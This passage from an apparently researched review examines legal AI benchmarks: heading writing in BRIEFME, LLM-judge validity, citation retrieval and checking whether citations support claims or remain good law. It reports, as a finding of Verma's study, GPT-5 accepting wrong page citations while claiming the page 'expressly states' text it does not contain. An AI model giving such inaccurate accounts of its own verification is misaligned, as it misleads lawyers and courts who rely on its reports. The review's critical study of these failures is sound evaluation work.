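| 4 | Sets out the issue with relevant facts and reasons, but could be slightly clearer |
| 3 | Identifies the issue but is generic or unpersuasive |
| 2 | Works only as a vague label for the section |
| 1 | Misstates the issue or misrepresents the section |

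For completion, the judge also considers how well the heading fits with those around it.

A heading can be accurate and still get a 3. The bakery's heading I, "The liability clause does not cover fire damage", gives a conclusion without a reason, and the instructions list "The invalidity judgment should be reversed" as a bad heading for the same fault. The bakery's lawyer gives the reasons directly below, in headings A and B. But when the judge grades a summary, it is given only one section and one heading, so it cannot take those other headings into account.

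The judge's ratings also measure something other than similarity to the lawyer's heading. The team trained a version of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, on lawyers' headings. In guided completion, it came closest to the lawyers' wording, with a ROUGE-1 score (overlap in single words) of 33.1, but the judge gave it 3.6. GPT-4o, with three examples in its prompt, had a ROUGE-1 score of 25.5 and got 4.3 from the judge. A model can therefore get a high rating in this task for a heading that suits the gap, even if it hasn't found the argument the lawyer made there.

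### The scores

The table shows the judge's average ratings. The main set contains the questions left after the judge filtered out weak ones. The last column for each task covers briefs from February 2025 or later.

| Who wrote the heading | Summary, main set | Summary, unfiltered | Summary, 2025 briefs | Completion, main set | Completion, unfiltered | Completion, 2025 briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
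| Lawyers | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o, without examples | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without examples | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with examples | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on BRIEFME | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Random sentence or heading | 2.1 | 2.1 | – | 1.4 | 1.3 | – |

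Elsewhere in their paper, Woo and colleagues give slightly higher unfiltered averages for lawyers, 3.5 for summaries and 3.7 for completion. The 3.7 is an average over every heading in a table of contents, whereas the 3.5 for completion in the results seems to cover only the headings removed to make test questions. The lawyers score well below GPT-4o on either figure.

Including examples in the prompt lowered the scores of every model except GPT-4o in the summarisation task, by 39 percent on average. The choice of examples may partly explain the drop. The team took them from real briefs, and one of the three presents "INTEREST OF AMICUS CURIAE" as the right answer, which is the kind of label the grading model marks down. But Llama's score of 2.6 is not far above the score for a random sentence from the section, so Llama may also have been continuing the lawyer's text instead of writing a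 heading for it.

Some headings were poor despite the average rating of 4.3. When GPT-4o was given examples, the judge rated 14 of its 500 completions at 3 or lower. If such headings occur independently, a brief with seven headings has about an 18 percent chance of containing at least one. A poor heading matters less than a bad citation, because the lawyer who wrote the section can quickly see whether the heading fits. For example, one of Llama's summaries correctly said that courts disagreed about a securities law but added a point about liability for misstatements that the section did not discuss.

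### Who checked the judge

Woo and colleagues first tried to compare the language model judge with human raters. They recruited raters through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and paid them an average of $13.70 an hour. The raters had degrees in administration and law and worked in legal roles in the United States. To qualify, they had to tell a brief's real heading from one taken from an unrelated brief in at least six of seven questions. About a third of the candidates failed, though the test should be easy for anyone used to reading briefs.

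In a first study, 17 raters scored 42 headings without knowing that GPT-4o had written 19 of them. They gave the lawyers' headings an average of 3.19 and GPT-4o's 3.60. The judge's averages were closer together, at 3.43 and 3.53, which suggests that the judge was not simply more generous to models than people are. The raters' scores are the only direct evidence from people that the model's headings were better, but the sample is small and the team soon had reason to doubt the raters.

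For a second study, the researchers rewrote the instructions and disabled copying and pasting. Three raters scored ten headings for each task. Their ratings of the same heading had a standard deviation of roughly 1.2 points for summaries and 1.1 for completions, which is large on a five-point scale. Some of their reasons were so generic that the researchers suspected the raters of using AI tools, and one rater complained that a heading was short and "boring".

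The team then changed its method and had one of its researchers, who had a legal background, read all the ratings with the reasons given for them and score each rating from 1 (unfair) to 5 (fully fair). The ratings were in random order and the reasons were paraphrased to hide who had written them. The model judge's average score was 4.6 for summaries and 4.9 for completions. The best human rater averaged 4.2 and 4.3, and the worst averaged 2.4 and 3.1.

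This shows that one member of the team that wrote the judge's instructions considered it better than these particular raters. It is weaker evidence that the judge's ratings are correct. A reader could find both a 3 and a 4 fair for the same heading if each came with a sensible reason, and language models are good at producing sensible reasons. A stronger test would have several outside appellate lawyers rate the same headings without seeing the judge's ratings, and then measure agreement.

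The same researcher also reviewed 105 of the models' summaries and 147 of their completions, and found that the judge had mostly separated good headings from poor ones. Headings rated 4 or 5 named specific legal principles and made a clear assertion, while those rated 1 were often sentence fragments or stray citations. The researcher could seldom see a difference between a 4 and a 5. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 14B both wrote "The Plan and Its Districts Violate the Equal Protection Clause" for the same gap, and the judge gave one a 4 and the other a 5. Another pair got a 3 and a 4, though the main difference was that one heading ended in "this litigation" and the other in "this case".

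### The judge as a filter

The filter also used the line between 3 and 4 as its cutoff for summarisation questions, removing about 43 percent of them. For completion, it removed the roughly 22 percent of tables of contents with an average grade below 3.5. If two nearly identical headings can fall on opposite sides of the line, the filter must have discarded some good ones.

The filter probably also removed some bad data. When the program had matched a heading to the wrong text, the heading would have misrepresented its section, and the judge would have rated it low. The judge would also have given low ratings to stock titles that nobody would want a model to imitate. The 43 percent overstates how many headings the lawyers wrote badly, because some of the low ratings reflect mistakes in making the dataset.

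Filtering with the grader also affects the reference answers, because only headings that o3-mini rated well remain. A model trained on them will learn from o3-mini's ratings as well as from the lawyers' writing. The unfiltered set, which Woo and colleagues kept and tested separately, is better for studying how lawyers write.

### Did the models beat the lawyers?

Woo and colleagues conclude that models can write better headings than the lawyers did. The judge most often faulted the lawyers' headings for unpersuasive phrasing and a weak connection to the surrounding headings. The researchers point out that the filter favors the lawyers by removing their worst work, and that GPT-4o still leads on the full set. It also leads on briefs published after its training.

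GPT-4o's lead in summarisation is weaker evidence on the main set than on the unfiltered set. Every lawyer's heading in the main set had a rating of 4 or 5, so an average of 4.0 means that nearly all of them had a 4. To average 4.3, GPT-4o needed a 5 on at least about a quarter of its headings. Its lead therefore comes almost entirely from the difference between a 4 and a 5, which the researcher who reviewed the ratings found partly arbitrary. The gap of 0.9 on the unfiltered set comes largely from lawyers' headings that the judge rated 3 or lower.

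A more serious problem is that the models were given some of the criteria in the judge's rubric. Their instructions for summarisation asked for a complete, affirmative sentence that states the conclusion, hints at the reasoning and does not order the court to act. The lawyers were writing for the Supreme Court and had never seen the rubric. The models were also told to use ordinary capitalisation, and the judge's instructions describe headings in all capitals as very hard to follow. Lawyers often write their main headings in all capitals, so the judge may have marked them down for a layout convention if it saw the headings as typed.

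LLM judges often rate longer answers higher, and Llama's headings were long, but length is not a good explanation for the results because GPT-4o's completions for the 2025 briefs averaged 28 or 29 tokens, against 27 for the lawyers'. The judge also showed no obvious bias towards its own maker's models, since Llama and Qwen did about as well as GPT-4o. It could still be biased towards the style of language models in general.

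SummaC, a program that checks faithfulness by estimating whether a text supports a summary of it, ranked the headings differently from the judge. When it compared headings with whole paragraphs, it gave the lawyers' headings 38.0 and GPT-4o's 34.8. Some weaker models scored above the lawyers. These results show that the judge's preference for GPT-4o cannot be explained by greater faithfulness. They do not show that GPT-4o misrepresented the sections, because SummaC rewards copying and may penalise legitimate rephrasing.

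The results are good evidence that GPT-4o, when given detailed advice on writing headings, follows it more consistently than lawyers do. No judge or law clerk compared the two sets of headings, so the results don't show whether a court would find the model's headings more persuasive.

### A lenient judge in Poland

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) shows that an LLM judge can badly misgrade a legal text that reads well. The study had three models take the exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment from the facts of a case. Members of the official examining committee marked the models' papers by the usual standards, with a pass mark of 50 out of 100. GPT-4o then marked the same papers, with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt.

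| Paper written by | Total, examiners | Total, GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions, examiners | Use of legal provisions, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Bielik 2.6 (a Polish model) | 8 | 85 | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

The examiners failed all three papers, but GPT-4o would have passed them all comfortably. Its scores also reflected little of the difference in quality between them. The examiners described Bielik's paper as little more than an outline, with a judgment dated before the appeal had been filed, yet GPT-4o scored it only three points below GPT-4.1's.

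The examiners and GPT-4o nearly agreed about language. The examiners gave GPT-4.1 and Claude 7 points out of 10, and GPT-4o gave them 8. But they disagreed about the law, where the examiners found citations of nonexistent provisions and real provisions applied to the wrong issue. The examiners admitted that the papers had looked convincing to them too at first glance.

The study used only three papers and a single LLM judge, so it cannot show how often this happens. Grading a heading is also much easier than grading a judgment, because a heading is one sentence and, for summaries, the judge has the section the heading should reflect. BRIEFME's judge was not uniformly lenient either, since it gave random headings 1.4 in the completion task and found fault with a large share of the lawyers' work.

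The Polish result is most relevant to completion, where the judge has no text to compare the heading with. Suppose a model fills the gap at II.B in the bakery's table with "Ohio law voids any clause that limits liability for fire". A judge that lacked accurate information about Ohio law, or did not check it, might well give this heading a 5 because it is specific, confident and supports heading II. A lawyer who filed it could be making a false statement to the court. The judge's good marks for persuasive sentences do not show that it can catch legal errors, so a benchmark that grades legal substance, such as the 2026 test Legal Research Bench, needs its own validation.

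### Finding a gap that nobody has marked

Woo and colleagues tried realistic completion with only one model, Llama 3.1 70B, on 100 tables of contents. The model had to decide whether headings were missing, name their level, place them and write them.

| Level of the removed heading | Tables | Correct level | Correct place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 35 | 29 | 6 |
| Minor | 49 | 46 | 11 |
| Subheading | 16 | 11 | 1 |
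| Total | 100 | 86 | 18 |

Llama scored 100 percent for detecting that a heading was missing, which Woo and colleagues describe as perfect detection. But the counts by level add up to 100, so every table appears to have had a heading removed, and a program that always answered "yes" would have got the same score. Llama was also told that many tables of contents can be improved by adding headings. Testing whether it could tell a complete table from an incomplete one would have required some untouched tables.

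The 86 percent figure for heading level may be inflated too. The model could suggest several headings, and the researchers counted a success if the missing one was among them. If they applied the same rule to levels, a model that proposed one heading at each of the three levels would always be scored as right.

Llama's 18 percent for placement is the most informative figure, and it may be no better than chance. A table of average length has seven headings, so a removed heading could have come from any of seven places. A single random guess would be right about 14 percent of the time, and less often in a longer table. With only 100 tables, Llama's true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 27 percent.

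A suggestion in the wrong place may still be a good one, because the original table was not necessarily complete. In early trials, the team noticed that models tended to add subheadings under main headings that had none. Nobody graded these extra suggestions. Llama rarely identified the heading that the program had removed, but a lawyer might have found some of its other suggestions useful.

The 18 headings in the right place averaged 2.8, and none scored above 3. The same model averaged 4.3 when the gap was marked. Finding the gap and writing the heading in one step is harder, but the instructions also differed. The model was told to write a full sentence with a clear legal conclusion in guided completion, but only a specific, descriptive heading in the realistic version. If this difference accounts for much of the drop, then a good part of the 4.3 came from telling the model what the judge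 would reward.

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so its result is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. Realistic completion is the most useful of the three tasks to repeat with newer models. In the other two, GPT-4o scored so close to the top of the scale, and the top grades were so unreliable, that any improvement would be hard to detect.

### The check on new briefs

On the 168 briefs chosen to rule out contamination, the grading model's ratings were lower by an average of 0.7 percent for summaries and 4.5 percent for completion. The drop for completion is partly an artefact, because the researchers compared the filtered main set with new questions that they apparently had not filtered. Compared with the unfiltered main set, the drop is about 3 percent.

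Word overlap with the lawyer's heading is a better sign of memorisation than ratings are, since a model that recites a mediocre heading gets a mediocre rating. If GPT-4o had been reciting headings, its overlap should have been lower on briefs it could not have seen. Without examples, its ROUGE-1 score instead rose from 30.0 on the unfiltered older briefs to 31.7 on the new ones for summaries, and from 23.4 to 29.8 for completion. Memorisation therefore seems to have contributed little to GPT-4o's results.

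The check does not apply to later models, which could have been trained on the test material. Briefs from early 2025 have been public for well over a year, as have BRIEFME's questions and answers, which the team put on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Developers also have more and more legal text in a convenient form. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open training collection of about two trillion tokens that includes legal and administrative documents, mostly from the European Union and the United States.

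A tester can easily repeat the check with newer Supreme Court briefs but must keep o3-mini as the grader. If a newer model replaced it and graded more strictly, scores would fall even if the headings were just as good, so the tester would also have to regrade the old answers with the new model.

### Other ways to test for a missing argument

Woo and colleagues took the structure of each argument from the lawyer's table of contents. Brena, Jurayj and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law*, instead had two law students mark up the arguments in 42 court opinions on the taxation of corporate reorganisations. The students linked each rule and each piece of analysis to the conclusion it supported, producing a tree for each argument. The researchers then hid one part of a tree and had search programs look for the missing sentence or sentences in the opinions.

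Because the answer is a sentence that already exists, no LLM judge is needed, but the task becomes search rather than writing. When the candidates came from the same opinion and excluded the answers to other questions, the best program had a right sentence among its first 20 results for 80 percent of questions. There were only about 109 candidates on average, so 20 random picks would succeed perhaps a third of the time. With about 1,057 candidates from several opinions, the specially trained programs succeeded on less than 16 percent of questions, and BM25, an old word-search formula, did best with 42 percent.

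Two of the experts independently marked up ten opinions, and they often disagreed about the trees. Kappa was at most 0.36 on whether one passage directly supported another, but reached 0.59 on whether one supported another through any number of steps. The experts could often agree that a fact led to a conclusion, but not on the steps in between.

That casts some doubt on Llama's 18 percent for placement. Using a lawyer's table of contents saves researchers from having to annotate the text, but it records only how one person divided up an argument. If two trained readers divide the same opinion into different steps, a model may reasonably put a missing step somewhere the lawyer did not.

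Neither test includes the other side's arguments, although lawyers often write a section to answer a point their opponent has raised. One of BRIEFME's missing headings is "Defendants' Objections Are Meritless". A model could guess this heading from the three subheadings that begin with "Defendants'", but without them it would need the defendants' brief to know there were objections to answer.

*Using LLMs to Model Arguments in U.S. Supreme Court Briefs* (Zheng, Williams and Ludäscher, 2025) represents all the briefs in a case, from both sides, as a formal model of its arguments, and uses language models to identify attacks, meaning arguments that count against other arguments. A related short paper, *Modeling U.S. Supreme Court Briefs with Computational Argumentation* (2025), builds such a model entirely from the structure the briefs already have. In the oven case, the manufacturer's argument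 that the clause covers fire damage would attack the bakery's heading I. If the manufacturer also argued that the bakery had ignored a safety warning, and nothing in the bakery's brief attacked that argument, a reader could see from the model that it was unanswered, which the bakery's table of contents alone could not show.

This work is at an early stage, and a map of attacks does not by itself supply the missing reply. But a completion test could use the map to better define what is missing, as an opposing argument that the brief does not answer, whether or not the lawyer wrote a heading for it.

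*AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese benchmark in which models draft an appeal court's judgment from the first court's decision and any new facts. The best set-up correctly predicted in 67 percent of cases whether the court would uphold the decision. But courts upheld 89 percent of the decisions in the dataset, so if the test questions have the same mix, always predicting that the court would uphold the decision would have been more accurate.

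## Finding a case to cite, and judging whether it supports the point

The bakery's lawyer has written "Courts read an unclear clause against the company that drafted it" and needs a case to cite in support. BRIEFME's third task tests whether a program can find one. Each of its 91,086 questions is a passage from a Supreme Court brief with one citation masked, and the program ranks 24,525 cases by how well they fit the gap. The passages average 537 characters, or roughly 90 words.

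All 24,525 cases come from the briefs' own citations. This part of the task is therefore easier than real research, where a lawyer has to search millions of decisions, most of which nobody would ever cite to the Supreme Court. CLERC's collection is 75 times as large as this one.

### How the search programs work

Woo and colleagues tested five search programs. The simplest is BM25, the word-search formula from the CLERC tests. It scores each shared word as follows:

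credit for a word = rarity × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × L)

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the case, L is 1 for a case of average length and higher for longer ones, and k is a setting, often 1.2. Each repetition of a word adds less and less credit, so in a case of average length, a word that occurs 45 times gets only about twice the credit of a word that occurs once. BM25's main weakness is that it cannot match synonyms, such as "unclear" and "ambiguous".

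Dense retrieval can match texts that share no words, such as "unclear clause" and "ambiguous provision". A neural network converts the passage into a list of several hundred numbers and does the same for every case in advance. It is trained to give related texts similar lists. But a single list has to represent a long stretch of text, so a detail such as the exact wording of a legal test can get lost. Woo and colleagues used one general-purpose dense retriever, DPR, and two designed for legal cases, SAILER and CaseEncoder.

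ColBERT, the fifth program, keeps a separate list of numbers for every word or part of a word. For each word in the passage, it finds the most similar word in the case, and it adds up the similarity scores. "Unclear" can still match "ambiguous", but "thermostat" scores high only if the case contains a similar word.

Reranking is a second step that works with any of the five. A slower model reads the passage and one candidate case together and scores how well they fit. Doing this for all 24,525 cases would take too long, so the reranker only reorders the first results. Most opinions are too long for it, so the team split them into 512-token pieces and used the highest score.

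### How often they found the case

The table shows the percentage of questions for which the right case was among the first results.

| Search program | First | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 7.6 | 19.6 | 27.4 | 55.2 |
| BM25, reranked | 10.0 | 23.4 | 33.2 | 55.2 |
| DPR | 1.1 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 19.6 |
| SAILER | 2.2 | 7.3 | 11.6 | 30.3 |
| CaseEncoder | 2.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 27.0 |
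| ColBERT | 10.7 | 21.2 | 28.7 | 51.4 |
| ColBERT, trained on BRIEFME | 11.8 | 26.4 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| ColBERT, trained and reranked | 13.7 | 31.5 | 36.3 | 58.5 |

Even the best system left the right case out of its top five for more than two-thirds of the questions. Reranking cannot recover a case that the first search missed, so the last column stays the same. BM25 left the right case out of its first 100 results 45 percent of the time. The two legal programs did badly, perhaps because they need each opinion divided into parts such as facts and reasoning. Woo and colleagues used a language model to mark the parts and suspect that it was not accurate enough.

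The untrained programs' scores seem to come from about 450 questions, although the test set has 9,109. In a breakdown by length, the shortest passages make up 1.8 percent of the questions, and every score for that group is a multiple of 12.5 percent, which suggests it has eight questions. With about 450 questions in total, the margin of error is about four points, so it is unclear whether BM25 or untrained ColBERT is better. The 12-point gap between BM25 and the best system is too large to be due to chance.

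Each of these programs takes one passage and returns one list. The team did not test a search agent, which could read the first results, try other search terms, open an opinion and look for the relevant page. The newest programs tested date from 2023, so 31.5 percent is a poor estimate of how well the research tools of late 2026 would do. An agent tested on these questions should not have access to the open web, because the briefs are public and it could look up the original brief.

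A search tool does not always help. *CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) contains 6,294 claims about Supreme Court law in everyday language. A program must decide whether the Court's decisions support each claim and name the decisions. GPT-4o did worse with unrestricted web search than without it, often because it picked up only loosely related cases. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may search more carefully.

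### When more than one case would do

Suppose the bakery's lawyer cites *Mastrobuono v. Shearson Lehman Hutton* (1995), in which the Supreme Court read an unclear contract against the brokerage firm that had drafted it. A search program's top result is *United States v. Seckinger* (1970), in which the Court applied the same rule against the government. Either case would support the general rule, but if *Mastrobuono* ranks sixth, the program's recall at 5 for this question is zero. An Ohio Supreme Court decision might be better than both, since the meaning of the contract is a question of state law, but it wouldn't count as a correct result either.

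A legally trained member of Woo and colleagues' team reviewed 40 passages for which neither BM25 nor ColBERT had the right case in its top five results. BM25 had found at least one case on the same topic as the right one for 31 of the passages, and ColBERT for 32. All five cases were on that topic for 15 passages with BM25 and 17 with ColBERT.

The reviewer was much stricter about whether a lawyer could have used the cases. Both programs had found a plausible citation for only two of the 40 passages. If BM25 finds a usable alternative in 5 percent of its failures, crediting these would raise its recall at 5 from about 20 to about 24 percent. This estimate is rough, because the true share could be from under 1 to about 17 percent, and the count leaves out passages for which only one program found a good alternative. Still, it suggests that having a single reference answer is not the main reason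 for the low scores.

A case can be on the right topic and still not support the point. *Is this Citation on Point?* gives the example of a brief on whether courts may review how states draw congressional districts. The brief quotes *Wesberry v. Sanders* (1964), which says they may. *Bartlett v. Strickland* (2009) is also about drawing districts, so someone sorting cases by topic would probably count it as a match. But *Bartlett* interprets the Voting Rights Act rather than the part of the Constitution at issue, and it does not contain the quoted words.

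The right case to cite may also be about a different subject from the brief. In one of the failures that Woo and colleagues describe, the brief is about how to deliver legal papers to a foreign government. The masked citation is to a bankruptcy case, which the lawyer cited for a general rule about reading statutes. BM25 returned cases about the immunity of foreign states, and ColBERT returned immigration cases. Both matched the subject of the dispute instead of the rule the lawyer was citing a case for. In three other failures, the passage was so short or lacked so much context that even an experienced lawyer would have struggled to name the case.

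### Does the cited page support the sentence?

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Apurv Verma deliberately replaced a citation to *Wesberry* with one to *Bartlett* to see whether a language model would detect the error, and the model accepted it. In the test, a model gets a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited case, so it doesn't have to search for the case. It must say whether the case supports the statement. If the citation includes a pincite, the model gets only the cited page or pages.

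Many citations are not meant to support a point, so Verma and three legal analysts divided citations into three types. A substantive citation supports a legal rule. A procedural citation records what happened to a case, for example that a higher court affirmed it. A secondary citation gives background, a comparison or a contrary view. The test uses only substantive citations, which made up 69 percent of the BRIEFME sample and 70 percent of the CLERC sample. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the citations and agreed with the analysts on 83 percent of about 80 examples, so some citations in the test probably belong to the other two types.

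Verma then corrupted the citations in three ways:

- **Easy:** a case from an unrelated document replaces the original.
- **Medium:** a case from elsewhere in the same document replaces it. This was possible only for the court opinions from CLERC.
- **Hard:** the case stays the same, but the page number changes.

The table shows results for eight of the 14 model configurations. A false alarm is a correct citation that the model rejected. All figures are percentages.

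| Model | Opinions: easy caught | Medium caught | Hard caught | False alarms | Briefs: easy caught | Hard caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 92 | 61 | 35 | 99 | 80 | 51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98 | 74 | 38 | 11 | 96 | 52 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 88 | 56 | 12 | 100 | 77 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 90 | 49 | 16 | 98 | 64 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 100 | 90 | 60 | 13 | 99 | 82 | 14 |
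| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 93 | 44 | 8 | 99 | 65 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 | 81 | 37 | 4 | 97 | 54 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 89 | 56 | 11 | 100 | 83 | 12 |

The models caught nearly all the easy errors but missed many of the wrong pages. GPT-4o's 61 percent on opinions is less impressive because it also rejected about a third of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the fewest correct citations but missed the most wrong pages.

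In practice, correct citations far outnumber wrong ones, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than errors caught. Suppose a brief has 50 citations with page numbers, two of which point to the wrong page. At its rates for briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably catch one or both errors, but it would also reject about six of the 48 correct citations. A lawyer would have to check seven or eight pages to find one or two errors. That is quicker than checking all 50, but the lawyer would have to accept the risk of missing an error.

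The results for wrong pages in briefs are imprecise. Only 145 of the BRIEFME citations had page numbers, and probably about 100 were left after sorting, so each score could be off by seven to ten points. This imprecision may explain part of the difference between briefs and opinions. Verma suggests that briefs make narrower statements, which would make a mismatch more obvious, but does not test this.

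A wrong page is also a less serious error than a wrong case, because a judge who finds nothing on page 371 can still find the support elsewhere in the opinion. The medium errors are more damaging to an argument, because the substituted case is real and related but does not support the statement. The models missed between 7 and 26 percent of these errors. LePhantomCite tests for another serious error, citing a real case but misstating its holding.

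The answer key has some errors too. The analysts labelled 23 citations from each source without seeing the key, and on average agreed with it on 88 percent of those from opinions and 84 percent of those from briefs. Some of the corrupted citations may support the statement by chance, and a model that accepted one would be marked wrong for a correct answer.

### Quotations from the wrong page

When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page, its explanation was often misleading. One opinion quotes page 364 of a decision about Donald Trump's Atlantic City casino for the rule that courts must read statements to investors in context. Verma changed the page number to 371, a page about competition between casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported it by quoting a sentence about context that does not appear on page 371. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly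 states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. A lawyer who read only the explanation would have no reason to open the case.

Some quotations in the explanations that Verma calls fabricated may come from the models' training data. For *SEC v. Chenery*, GPT-5 quoted the phrase "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement", from a famous passage that is in the opinion but not on the page the model received. GPT-5 had probably memorized it in training. If so, models may do worse on well-known cases than on obscure ones, because they have memorized more of the text.

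A program that searched for quoted words would catch many of these errors. When GPT-5 wrongly accepted a page and the paragraph contained a quotation, the quoted words were missing from that page 92 percent of the time. But the search would have to allow for small changes, since judges often alter what they quote.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the model to check that any quoted words were on the page and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. With this prompt, the models caught 10 to 28 percentage points more of the wrong pages in opinions and 7 to 36 points more in briefs, but false alarms rose by 1 to 25 points. Verma concludes that the prompt made models more likely to reject pages in general, not better at telling wrong pages from right ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash fits that conclusion, since its false alarms on briefs rose from 12 to 37 percent, but Claude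 Opus 4.6 does not. It caught 77 percent of the wrong pages in briefs, up from 54, while its false alarms rose only from 5 to 7 percent.

In a small extra test, Verma replaced the right case with one that the right case distinguishes (explains why it does not apply) or criticises. With the ordinary prompt, every model caught at least 67 percent of these swaps, and none caught more than 61 percent of the wrong pages in opinions. This suggests that the swaps are easier to detect than wrong pages, at least in opinions, although Verma suggests they may be even harder. The evidence is weak because the two sets of swaps had fewer than 40 examples each.

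### Claims checked against a whole decision

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) describes PARCEL, a benchmark that gives the model the full decision rather than a page. The model must judge whether the decision supports, contradicts or does not address the short explanation that a lawyer put in brackets after citing it, such as "(holding that the clause does not cover fire damage)".

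The researchers had a language model write 849 explanations supported by 85 decisions that New York's highest court issued in 2024 and 2025. The model also wrote false versions. Some contradict the decision, for instance by reversing the outcome or attributing the majority's view to a dissenting judge. Others add a plausible detail or a precedent that the decision never mentions. The decisions contradict half of the 3,396 total claims and do not address another quarter. The model received 180 explanations from real briefs, but only as examples of style.

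Of the seven models tested, Gemini 3 Flash judged 97 percent of the claims correctly, and all but one of the others judged at least 90 percent correctly. Most of the dangerous errors were on claims the decision did not address. The models accepted 15.4 percent of these as supported, compared with 4.3 percent of the claims the decision contradicted. Llama 3.3 70B accepted almost half of the unaddressed claims, despite an overall accuracy of 81 percent. The models were least accurate on invented references to a precedent, averaging 72 percent.

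The seven models together recognised 97.8 percent of the supported claims, a higher rate than any model achieved on real citations in Verma's main test. This is probably because PARCEL's supported claims were written by a model that had just read the decision and was told to write something the decision supports. Lawyers often stretch a case a little, and a checker has to decide how much stretching is acceptable, but PARCEL contains hardly any such borderline claims.

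The winner, Gemini 3 Flash, may also have had an advantage, because Demir and Canbaz used it to extract the explanations from the briefs and apparently to write the claims as well. It may therefore have been judging text it had produced. They don't report having lawyers check the finished labels, and at least one label is debatable. A decision upholds a conviction under section 600(2)(a) of New York's traffic law, and a claim describes the offence as leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. The section does cover that offence, but the decision gives only the section number, so the label is "not found". Most models answered "supported".

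The researchers treat this as an error because the models relied on legal knowledge from training instead of the text, though a lawyer would probably accept the description. Relying on that knowledge is harmful when the law recalled is not in the cited case, as with GPT-5's quotations from the wrong page. A test that penalises both kinds of answer equally will make models look somewhat less reliable than they are.

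### Is the case still good law?

A case can fully support a sentence and still no longer be valid authority because a later court has overruled it. Lawyers usually check this with a citator, a commercial service whose editors label each case to show how later decisions have treated it. But when Paul Hellyer compared the three main American citators in 2018, he found many missing or wrong labels.

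*Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tests language models against Hellyer's corrected labels. Each of its 239 questions pairs an earlier case with a later opinion that discusses it, and the model must classify how the later opinion treats the earlier case. The broad version has five categories: the later court invalidated the earlier case, criticised it, limited it, noted a conflict about it, or cited it neutrally. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on this version, with 79.1 percent. On a finer scheme with labels such as "questioned by" and "declined to extend by", GPT-5-mini scored highest, with 67.7 percent.

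These scores are less impressive than they look, because "limited" was an acceptable answer to 156 of the 239 questions. A program that always answered "limited" would be right 65 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash also recognised only 70 percent of the 30 invalidated cases, which are the ones a lawyer most needs to know about.

Since some mistakes matter more than others, Demir and Canbaz also placed the categories on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (invalidated) and measured how far each answer was from the right one. Calling an invalidated case neutral counts as an error of 4, and calling it criticised counts as 1. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average error, 0.39. The program that always answers "limited" would average about 0.6 or slightly lower, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.58. A model can have a low average error and still give a few disastrous answers, so the share of invalidated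 cases it misses is more useful to a lawyer.

It is unclear how much text the models received. Demir and Canbaz write in one place that they supplied only the paragraphs about the earlier case, and in another that they supplied the full opinion. If the models received only those paragraphs, the test did not measure whether they could find them in the full opinion.

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) uses full opinions. Its dataset contains 236 examples in which a majority of the Supreme Court explicitly overruled an earlier decision. A model received the later opinion, typically about 17,600 words long, and had to name every case it overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 73 percent of the time and GPT-5 71 percent. Some failures were partial. For example, one model named only one of the two cases overruled in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991).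 GPT-5 was right for 82 percent of the overrulings since 1954 but only 35 percent of those before 1882, although the dataset has just 17 from that earlier period.

The models did not do reliably better when the question included the answer. They were asked whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, and the correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 said yes in 75 percent of the 236 examples and no in 55 of them. A lawyer who trusted those 55 answers would keep citing overruled cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes only 42 percent of the time and mostly answered "unknown" otherwise, which is safer but not much help. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the two cases, both models correctly said no every time, but comparing the dates is enough to answer that question.

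Two of the five models named the overruled cases in only 1 or 2 percent of the examples. The opinions state the answer outright, so scores this low may reflect a problem with the set-up rather than with the models' legal understanding.

CaseFacts also has a category of 500 claims that rest on overruled decisions. Putta and colleagues found these by looking for contradictions between claims from different cases. A language model decided whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, and the team then checked that the later case had ended in an outcome such as "reversed". But "reversed" normally means that the Supreme Court rejected the lower court's ruling, not that it overruled its own precedent. The 43 overruled claims in the test set are more trustworthy because people reviewed them. The reviewers approved only 74 percent of the overruled claims, compared with about 90 percent of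 the others, so many of the 457 in the training set are probably wrong.

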